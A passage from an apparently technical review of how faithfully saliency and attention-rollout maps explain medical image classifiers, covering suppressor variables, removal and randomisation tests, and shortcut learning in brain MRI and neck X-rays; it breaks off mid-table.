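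A gradient map of this model would put half its weight on the background, so its relevance mass accuracy would be only 0.5. The map would still be faithful, because the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 75% without the background. It would mislead only a reader who concluded that the background contains signs of the disease.

The suppressor can even receive more weight than the signal. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the first measurement correlates at 0.83 with the label and the second at only 0.04. The best linear combination of the two correlates at 0.92 with the label and gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

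Proxies and suppressors look alike on a map, but a simple experiment can distinguish them. A new model trained on the bright region alone will predict the label if that region is a proxy, but not if it is a pure suppressor.

Brain researchers commonly train a linear classifier on recordings of brain activity and read its weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. The weights have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so a location's weight alone cannot show which of the two it is for.

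For linear models, they offer a conversion. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and w holds the model's weights, then

a ∝ Σw

gives the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each measurement varies together with the model's output. In the example with four cases, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the signal in x₁ alone, but it no longer shows that the model uses x₂. The weights tell a reader what the model uses, and the pattern tells a reader where the signal is. The two agree only if the measurements are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain data. The formula does not apply to a deep network, although deep networks have the same problem.

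Suppressors also complicate the results of Siegel and colleagues, because their correction creates them. A corrected hippocampal volume shows whether the hippocampus is large for a particular brain, so a network also needs information from the rest of the brain to predict it accurately. The rest of the brain then acts as a suppressor, like x₂ in the example. The check that removes the region cannot detect this, because removing x₁ in the example also reduces the model to guessing.

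In the study's main text, any weight outside the target region counts as an error of the method. According to the supplement, some of that weight could come from suppressors, but medical users need to see the regions directly related to the label. That requirement is reasonable if the aim is to learn about a disease, but it differs from faithfulness, which would require the map to show the suppressors too.

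Grad-CAM's misses are therefore stronger evidence of unfaithful maps than relevance propagation's false positives. The networks could predict almost nothing without the target region, so a faithful map has to include it. Some of the false positives, however, may be regions the model used to estimate the target's relative size. Suppressors probably do not account for all the false positives, since the maps tended to highlight high-contrast structures across many labels. SmoothGrad's low rate is also less conclusive than it looks. If the suppressor effect is spread thinly over the whole brain, even a faithful map would show it only faintly, and the scoring ignores faint weights.

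### Benchmarks that insert a signal into the image

Another way to know the right answer is to put the signal into the image. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 small images for each of several tasks in which a model has to tell apart Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks. In the simplest task, one class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right. In harder tasks, the shapes vary in position and rotation, or the class depends on whether the two shapes match (both brighter or both darker than the background) or differ (one brighter, one darker).

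The background was independent noise in each pixel, blurred noise, or a picture from ImageNet. Blurring creates suppressors because it gives a pixel just outside the shape nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside it. A model can then subtract the outside pixel from the inside one to make the shape clearer.

Sixteen saliency methods generally did worse with blurred noise than with independent noise. When the shapes could move and the noise was blurred, nearly all of them scored lower than a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. Two methods designed partly to handle suppressors did well on the simplest task but not on most of the others. Two networks that solved the same task could have very different maps, with errors in different parts of the background.

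XAI-TRIS counts all weight on suppressors as an error, because it considers a pixel important only if the pixel is statistically related to the label. It also objects to faithfulness as a standard because a faithful map can highlight suppressors. Under this definition of importance, the best map for the example with four cases would leave out a measurement that the model needs. The benchmark's scores are therefore more useful for judging whether a map finds the evidence of a disease than for judging whether it describes the model.

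Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can at least distinguish a model that relies on an inserted cue from one that does not. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three sets of photographs. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third set had no watermarks.

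The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and class, but 0.79 on images without that link. The second group scored 0.89 on both. But all five saliency methods in the study, including two versions of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark in every group, even in networks trained without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much weight the area received, while the watermark's relation to the class during training explained at most 3%. The watermark also received much less weight when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

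Some of this weight may be legitimate. A network trained on images half of which were watermarked might detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, as it would with any suppressor. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect their output. Even so, a user checking whether a model has learned a misleading cue would see much the same picture in all three cases. The study did not include SmoothGrad or attention maps.

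Altering the image has a drawback that changing the label avoids. Siegel and colleagues argue that a model trained on inserted lesions learns to detect an artificial pattern, so the results may not carry over to real anatomy. The inserted signal may also be too easy to see. In XAI-TRIS, the task with moving shapes was solvable only when the shapes were much more conspicuous than most objects in real images, and some maps may have scored well there simply because they highlight conspicuous things.

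*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, 2026) presents software meant to make inserted lesions more realistic. The software takes a slice of a healthy brain scan and a box chosen by the user, and generates a lesion inside the box. Every pixel outside the box stays the same, so any difference between the healthy and altered scans must lie inside it. One version learns what lesions look like only from scans labelled healthy or diseased, by training a generator against a second network that learns to detect generated images. The other adapts Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator.

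The results are mixed. The researchers compared sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower for sets that are more alike. The first version's images were slightly closer to the diseased scans (41.69) than unaltered healthy scans were (41.75). The second version's images were slightly further from the diseased scans (7.61) than the healthy ones were (5.84). The researchers point out that the measure covers the whole image, most of which they left unchanged, and that many of the lesions look convincing. Others were faint or looked like missing tissue.

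The software learned from "diseased" scans that were themselves artificial. An earlier project had made them by adding patches of smoothed noise to scans of healthy brains, so the new lesions imitate those patches rather than real disease. Wilming and colleagues name real lesions as the next step and have not yet used their images to score any saliency method.

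## Removing patches and scrambling weights: the standard faithfulness tests

Corrected labels and inserted signals only help with models that researchers build for the purpose. Nobody knows in advance what evidence an ordinary model uses, so researchers test its maps in other ways. In removal tests, they remove the patches that a map marks as important and record how the output changes. In randomisation tests, they scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the map changes.

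### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes an image's patches one at a time, starting with the brightest in the map, and records the model's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

Suppose that an image has only four patches: the core of a tumour, its edge, some healthy tissue and black background. The model's confidence in "tumour" is 0.9 for the whole image and 0.1 for an empty one. Map A ranks the patches in the order just given, and map B ranks them in the opposite order:

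| Patches removed | Confidence, map A | Confidence, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The usual score is the area under the curve, with the share of removed patches on the horizontal axis. Lower is better, so map A, at 0.325, does better than map B, at 0.675. In the insertion test, higher is better. Confidence for map A rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.675, while map B scores 0.325.

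Insertion gives the same two numbers because restoring patches in one order produces the same images as removing them in the opposite order. It therefore checks the bottom of the ranking, and a map does well if the model can do without the patches the map ranks last.

Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the patches. A nearly flat rollout map gets the same score as a map with one sharp peak if both rank the patches in the same order, so a good score is no evidence that the strength of the colours in a heatmap means anything.

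### The problem of the painted-over image

Removing a patch from an image means replacing it, usually with black, grey or a blur. No training image looked like this, so the model's confidence may fall because the image is strange, even if the patch held no evidence for the class.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that had been 76.7% accurate on normal photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

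ROAR (Remove and Retrain) computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the map, the worse the new networks should do.

Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 versions of gradient-based methods on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients did worse than a random choice of pixels. So did integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. All three had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad, which did best on the brain scans of Siegel and colleagues, also failed to beat the random choice. Two variants did far better, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging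 them and one that takes their variance.

Retraining deals with the strange images, but the networks that ROAR tests are no longer the network that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the data set. An artificial example in the ROAR paper shows how much this can matter. It has 16 measurements:

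x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is 1 if the signal z is positive. The disturbance η affects all 16 measurements and ε is noise, but only the first four measurements contain the signal, because the other entries of a are zero. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 measurements without the signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, and they count this as a failure of the deletion test. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative measurements.

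But the other 12 measurements are what Haufe and colleagues called suppressor variables. A linear model trained on all 16 can use them to cancel η, so removing them damages its predictions by leaving η in place. A retrained model doesn't need them, because the four informative measurements contain η in different proportions and can be combined to cancel it. The plain deletion test was therefore arguably right that the original model depended on the 12, even though ROAR correctly shows that the signal is in the other four.

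ROAR has other weaknesses. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed, as Hooker and colleagues note. A retrained network may also learn from the shape of the removed region, since a map that cuts out every bird exactly leaves a bird-shaped patch of grey. The test also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. One method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but about the same once its maps were smoothed. A likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing region.

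ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original model but replaces each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the image looks less unusual and the edges of the hole are harder to see. But the blend can restore some of the removed evidence, because the neighbours of a tumour pixel are often tumour as well.

Vision transformers allow another solution, attention masking. Each patch has its own token, so researchers can block all attention to that token instead of covering the patch with an artificial colour. One way is to set the token's raw attention scores to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of exactly zero after softmax.

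Masking has its own side effects. The masked token's share of attention goes to the other tokens, as in the worked example with three tokens. This can change the output even if the masked token had passed nothing on. If a model stores information about the whole image in background tokens, masking also removes that storage, whereas painting the patch black leaves the token available. A drop in confidence after masking therefore shows that the token matters to the computation, but not necessarily that its original pixels do.

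### Seven methods on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the method used to remove patches. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and kept 116 for testing. Their model had the same design as the Medical Slice Transformer of Müller-Franzes and colleagues, which processes each slice separately and then combines the slices.

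They compared seven methods: last-layer attention, rollout, gradient rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by their gradients. They removed patches in steps of 5%, in four ways. Two used extreme values, called black and white, that lay outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest value in each scan, and the fourth was attention masking. These are the deletion scores of the class-specific methods, where lower is better:

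| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, all the methods did clearly better than the random order, which scored 0.512. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and the random order scored 0.355, so this version alone would suggest that none of the maps was useful. The low score of the random order suggests that the model's confidence fell sharply after a few black patches, wherever they were.

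The paper stresses that the ranking of the methods also changes with the filler, but this effect is much less clear than the filler's effect on how well they do compared with a random order. Gradient rollout was narrowly ahead with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones. With attention masking, they tied over the whole curve, and gradient rollout led over the first 30% of the patches. These differences are smaller than their margins of error, so the two methods are better regarded as equal.

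This comparison left out plain rollout because it is class-agnostic. Poolpol and colleagues tested it only with attention masking, next to class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods. To make these versions, they averaged each method's maps over the three classes and used the absolute values of the gradients:

| Order of removal | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, class-agnostic |
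|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |

GMAR's class-specific deletion score is 0.445 here and 0.412 in the earlier comparison, although both used attention masking. The paper does not explain the difference.

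Rollout's score of 0.413 is clearly better than the 0.512 of a random order, so its maps contain some information about what the model depends on. It is 0.077 worse than the class-specific versions of Grad-CAM and gradient rollout. Without class information, gradient rollout matches rollout and Grad-CAM does worse. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from using class information, not from tracing information through the model better.

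That is plausible, although the class-agnostic versions differ in two ways. Absolute values mix evidence for a class with evidence against it, which could have hurt Grad-CAM by itself. The researchers describe these versions as a simple comparison and do not claim they are the best possible. Whatever the reason for the gap, rollout's lack of class information is a defect for a doctor who wants to know why the model chose "malignant".

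Rollout traces information back through the earlier layers, but this brought no measurable gain over last-layer attention on this model. For both methods, the researchers also multiplied each slice's map by the attention that slice received from the second part of the model. A map that ranked the slices well but ordered the patches within them at random might therefore also beat a fully random order. The study did not test such a map, so rollout's own share of the improvement is unknown.

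Poolpol and colleagues also don't establish whether the methods would rank the same way on a more accurate model, since theirs was right for only 57% of the test scans.

### Scores on cells, ultrasound and photographs

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient rollout on four transformers. They used microscope images of eight types of blood cell and ultrasound images of the breast. The deletion scores were:

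| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM consistently did better. Their deletion scores do not support this claim, because gradient rollout scored better for ViT and Swin on both kinds of image. The insertion scores support it better, since Grad-CAM won six of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost one.

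Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the models to explain, because it had the best scores with Grad-CAM. But a deletion score depends on the model as well as the map. A model that starts out less confident, or whose confidence drops sharply when pixels are masked, will have a low curve for any order of removal. In the breast MRI study, changing only the filler moved the random order's score by 0.16, more than the entire spread of Grad-CAM's scores on the ultrasound images. Barekatain and Glocker don't report a score for a random order, so their results can't show how much of DINO's advantage comes from the maps.

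For plain rollout, the clearest numbers come from photographs. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, removed the 196 patches of ViT-B/16's input one at a time by setting them to zero. They did this once with the least important patches first and once with the most important first, and subtracted the second area from the first. This amounts to an insertion score minus a deletion score, so a random order should get about 0 and higher is better. They used ImageNet, where the label names one object, and photographs with two classes of object from the VOC and COCO collections:

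| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

BiCAM, Su and Luo's own method, multiplies each attention weight by the value vector and the gradient of the class score, keeps negative results, and adds up the last eight of the twelve layers. It therefore avoids several of rollout's simplifications. On ImageNet, this moderately improves the score, from 0.27 to 0.38. On images with two classes, BiCAM scores about three times as high as rollout for VOC and more than twice as high for COCO.

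This is probably because rollout gives one map for both objects. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, it ranks the patches in the same order for either animal. If the zebra's patches come first, removing them will do little to the score for "elephant", and may even raise it. Medical scans often show several findings too, and rollout would have the same difficulty with one that contained both a tumour and a haemorrhage. Su and Luo's test uses blank patches without retraining, so the objection about unfamiliar images applies to its exact numbers.

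Some models hardly react to removal, which causes the opposite problem. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the first author of the thirteen-method benchmark, examined faithfulness correlation. This measure hides many random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total saliency with the resulting change in the output. Over 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. *HiLRP* suggests that modern vision transformers cope so well with hidden regions that the output barely changes, and concludes that the measure cannot tell good maps from bad ones.

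This claim is slightly too strong. If each average comes from 100 images, as in the paper's main benchmark, its standard error is about 0.02, so the highest and lowest averages probably differ. They are still far too small to support any conclusion about a single image's map. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) reports gains of 10% to 43% on the same measure over a method that weights attention by gradients. The two results may not conflict, because a large percentage gain on a correlation near zero can be tiny in absolute terms.

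Hiding larger areas gave more useful results. Nishankar and colleagues also compared maps with Shapley values, which average the effect of an image segment over many combinations of the other segments. Agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, a wide enough range to separate some of the methods. They did not include rollout in this comparison.

Sufian, Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware AI Nuclear Phenotyping in Human iPSC-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, ran a removal test on plain rollout with microscope images of cell nuclei. Their ViT-B/16 classified heart muscle cells by whether they had spent one to three days or four to six days in culture. They covered the 20% of patches with the highest rollout weight and compared the drop in the model's probability with the average drop from covering 30 random sets of the same size. Across 154 nuclei from 51 microscope fields, covering the patches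 selected by rollout did not lower the probability significantly more than covering random ones.

The result provides little evidence about off-object maps, because Sufian and colleagues considered only patches with at least 20% of their area inside the nucleus. Rollout could have put most of its weight on the background, and the test would not have detected it. The model also classified only 52.9% of the fields correctly, barely better than guessing, so its predictions gave rollout little to explain. The researchers sensibly treat rollout as a picture of the model's attention rather than an explanation.

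### Why the ranking differs from the one based on outlines

On breast MRI, Grad-CAM rarely hit the tumour in Chung and colleagues' study but tied for first place in Poolpol and colleagues' deletion test. The two studies used different models and scans, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But localisation and deletion scores also diverge within a single study.

Su and Luo also measured overlap with the object on ImageNet. Rollout had an intersection over union of 0.36 and Chefer and colleagues' method had 0.20, although rollout did worse in the removal test. Chefer and colleagues' maps had small bright areas, 91% of which lay on the object, but they covered only 22% of it. Overlap penalises a map for every part of the object it leaves dark, but a removal test does not if the model can recognise the object from the bright part, as it might recognise an elephant by its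 trunk.

BiCAM's settings show the same conflict. On VOC, using the last eight layers gave an overlap of 0.37 and a removal score of 0.463. Using all twelve lowered the overlap to 0.28 but raised the removal score to 0.475. Spreading the attention weights more evenly before the calculation lowered the overlap to 0.21 and raised the removal score to 0.490. Su and Luo chose the version with the best overlap, although it was not the most faithful by their own test.

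Overlap and deletion scores also diverge when the model relies on context outside the outline, such as swollen tissue around a tumour. A map that marks that context overlaps less with the outline but does better in the deletion test.

A map can also get the best overlap score without using the model. In *HiLRP*, a fixed blob in the centre of the picture had the best intersection over union of any map tested, because the objects in the photographs are large and central. The same blob might do well in a deletion test, since removing the centre first removes the object. A random order is therefore a weak baseline for removal tests too. Hooker and colleagues added a simple edge filter as a second control, and the basic gradient methods did no better than the filter. Poolpol and colleagues compared their maps only with a random order. Rollout may have beaten that baseline partly because it ranks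 breast tissue above empty air, which a brightness map would also do.

Two maps can also have the same score and still disagree. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout looked noticeably different, though their deletion scores over the whole test set were the same. When much of the evidence is redundant, removing patches in different orders can lower the model's confidence equally fast.

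### Scrambling the model and its labels

Removal tests check whether a map fits the model's behaviour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the more basic requirement that a trained model's map should differ from the map of a model that has learned nothing. They were concerned that some methods might only trace the edges in a picture. An edge detector needs no model, yet its output can look much like a saliency map and even highlight the parts of an object that seem relevant.

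Their first test replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. After each step, the researchers compare the new map with the original. In a variant, they scramble one layer at a time and leave the others intact. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images. The researchers train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compare its maps with those of a properly trained network. For example, if a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain the relation between scan and diagnosis.

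Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to convolutional networks and simpler fully connected ones, using ImageNet photographs and small images of digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the weights in every layer were random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies each pixel by a form of gradient, which leaves the picture itself visible in the map. Where a pixel is zero, as in the background of the digits, the score is zero whatever the gradient. Someone who looked only at the brightness of the map could have mistaken it for a valid explanation of an untrained network.

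Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A method that produced a new noise pattern for every set of weights would pass, because its maps would always change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questioned the failures, showing that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore combined several objects in each image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and give something different for an untrained one. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the revised test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Siegel and colleagues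 used a similar design, keeping the brain scans and changing the label.

The similarity measure can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled the weights of three networks that find objects in photographs. In one of them, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern, which can come from a network's architecture. Because of this pattern, the maps from the trained and fully scrambled networks received a high similarity score, even though the pattern's centre had moved across the image.

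The problem could be the method, whose maps mostly showed the grid, or the similarity score, which did not capture the shift in the pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that Faster R-CNN fails the test, but in another they count every method as having passed because the maps changed. Guided backpropagation did not have this problem with EfficientDet-D0. That network lacks the type of unit where the method discards negative gradients, so the method behaves like plain gradients there. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method. A method that passes on one architecture would therefore need to be tested again on another.

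### What randomisation would do to rollout

None of these studies ran the test on rollout. Two papers on transformers tested only their own methods' maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled the weights of a transformer designed to be easier to interpret and found that its maps changed greatly. *HiLRP* also reports that its maps depend on the learned weights.

We can partly predict from rollout's formula how its map would respond to scrambled weights. The test scrambles the final classifier first, which rollout does not use, so the map would stay exactly the same. Scrambling the last layer next would change only one of the twelve attention matrices, because the lower layers do not depend on the last one. A gradient map can change at both steps, since every gradient passes backwards through the scrambled layers.

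The example with three tokens shows how little the map might change. Assume that a scrambled layer spreads its attention evenly, as small random weights roughly do:

| Scrambled layers | Class | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.986 |
| Last one | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.984 |
| Last six | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.921 |
| All twelve | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With half of the network destroyed, the background still has 92% of the weight, and the order of the two patches is unchanged. The map becomes flat only when the lowest layers are destroyed too. A real model's map might change earlier, because its attention differs more between layers. But where the rows of the rollout matrix have nearly converged, as in the deeper models of Biccari and colleagues, the upper layers hardly affect the map.

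This matters for medical models because researchers often retrain only part of a network that was trained on photographs. Sufian and colleagues trained only the last layer and the classifier of their ViT-B/16 and froze the other eleven layers. For any image, eleven of the twelve attention matrices in their rollout maps were therefore the same as in the original network, which had not been trained on cell nuclei. Retraining with shuffled labels would not have changed those eleven matrices.

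## Cases in which the model did use something outside the object

Sometimes an attention map that falls outside the object correctly shows what the model used. Shortcuts are common in medical images because patients and healthy people in a data set often differ in more than their health. Hospitals may have scanned the two groups on different machines, marked their images differently or already treated one group. Training a network only to predict the label does not favor signs of the disease over these cues.

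When a model relies on something outside the object, researchers call it shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered the cues by changing the conditions, for example by using questioners who did not know the answer. A suspicious saliency map needs to be followed up with the same kind of test.

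### The outline of the brain in Alzheimer's disease

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks get a cue of this kind from skull-stripping, a routine preparation step in which software erases everything in a scan except the brain. They took 1,980 MRI scans from the widely used ADNI collection, half from 159 patients and half from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept each person's scans together when dividing the data into training, validation and test sets.

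The model was a small three-dimensional convolutional network, not a vision transformer. The researchers prepared the scans in eight ways and trained the network up to 30 times on each version. They either left the skull in or removed it, and either kept the grey values or converted the scan to pure black and white. In the black-and-white versions, every voxel above a brightness threshold became white and the rest black, which erased the contrast between grey and white matter. The table shows the average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

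| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

At the low threshold, a skull-stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain. Networks trained on these silhouettes were right 78.1% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points below networks trained on full scans. At higher thresholds, the shape of the ventricles is also visible, and at the highest, so is the shape of the hippocampus. Networks trained on these more detailed images were as accurate as those trained on full scans.

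Tinauer and colleagues describe accuracy as stable across the skull-stripped versions because few of their significance tests showed a difference. Each test compared two networks on only about 300 scans, so it could easily miss a loss of 3.5 points. The silhouettes may lack some useful information, but they clearly contain most of the information needed to classify the scans.

The study's relevance-propagation heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the brain tissue. This suggests that the network used the outline, but the maps alone are weak evidence. The study used a propagation rule that discards negative contributions, and Siegel and colleagues suspected that such rules highlight high-contrast structures regardless of the label. Skull-stripping creates a sharp edge around the whole brain, so the map might have a bright rim even if the network relied on the hippocampus.

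The maps of silhouettes also resembled the maps of full skull-stripped scans, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with only 0.13 between the maps of full scans with and without the skull. But the rule used to produce the maps gives no weight to voxels with a value of zero, so all maps of skull-stripped scans are blank outside the brain. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from the images rather than from what the networks learned.

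The results for the altered images don't depend on any mapping method. A silhouette has no texture, so a network cannot learn the texture of grey and white matter from it. At the low threshold, removing the skull raised accuracy from 62.5% to 78.1%, although neither version had grey values. The gain must have come from exposing the outline of the brain or from removing the rest of the head.

*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* supports the second explanation. Skull-stripping raised the accuracy of its MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to the removal of noise and irrelevant features. But noise cannot fully explain the results of Tinauer and colleagues. At the high threshold, their networks reached 78.0% with the skull still in the image, compared with 71.1% when they also had the grey values. This is probably because the high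 threshold turns the dark fluid around and inside the brain black, which makes the brain's shape stand out even without skull-stripping.

The experiment has the same limitation as ROAR, because the researchers trained new networks for each version of the scans. It shows that the brain's shape is enough for nearly full accuracy, but not that the network trained on full scans used the shape. That network probably did, since skull-stripping improved its accuracy by 10.5 points without adding anything to the brain tissue. A direct test would keep the trained network and show it a healthy person's brain cut out along a patient's outline. If the network classified the healthy brain as diseased, it would be using the outline.

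Whether the outline is a shortcut is also debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker of it. The researchers had warped every scan to fit a standard template, which reduces differences in shape but does not remove them. The remaining differences could come from real shrinkage or from the way the software cuts around a shrunken brain. Tinauer and colleagues call the result a Clever Hans effect because skull-stripping steers the network towards volume and away from changes in the tissue. The bright rim on their maps may therefore accurately show what the model uses without indicating that the model is wrong.

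Brain shape is more clearly a problem when it differs between databases. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, showed that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases even when they should not. If most patients came from one database and most healthy people from another, a network could seem to detect the disease when it was only recognising the database.

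Leaving the skull in brain scans also has risks. In *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer’s Disease Early Discovery*, Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca (2021) trained a convolutional network to sort 5,370 ADNI scans into five stages, from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. It was 86% accurate on average, but its maps sometimes highlighted the skull or the area outside it. The researchers suspected that the skull added noise and proposed removing it, but they did not test whether the network used it.

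The maps may have been wrong, because they came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. But the network may really have used the skull. ADNI contains repeated scans of many people, and Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca chose the training scans at random. If scans of the same person ended up in both the training and test sets, the shape of the skull could have identified the person and therefore the diagnosis. Blacking out the skull in the test scans would have shown whether the network depended on it.

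### Rulers and light bands in neck X-rays

Orthodontists time some treatments to the patient's growth spurt, and they estimate when it will happen from the shape of the second to fourth neck vertebrae. In *Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a Swin transformer and a ResNet-50 to sort side-view X-rays of the head and neck into six stages of vertebral growth. They developed the models with 708 X-rays from three manufacturers' machines and kept 200 from a fourth manufacturer's machines for testing.

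When the models received the whole X-ray, the maps frequently highlighted the scale rulers in the image and light bands near its edge, in both correctly and incorrectly classified cases. ResNet-50's maps also often covered the base of the skull and the teeth. The researchers judged the maps by eye and saw signs of possible shortcut learning.

Jiang and colleagues made the ResNet-50 maps with Grad-CAM and the Swin maps with what they call attention rollout, but standard rollout is undefined for Swin. They describe the Swin maps as self-attention aggregated across the layers and projected back onto the image. That description doesn't specify how they joined Swin's attention windows, combined layers of different sizes or replaced the class token's row. Different choices could produce different maps, so it is unclear what a bright ruler in the Swin maps means.

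The study's other experiments provide better evidence. In one of them, software cropped the X-rays to the neck vertebrae, which largely removed the rulers and bands. The researchers trained the models on both versions, with three random seeds each:

| Model | Test images | Whole X-ray | Cropped X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Same manufacturers | 49% | 49% |
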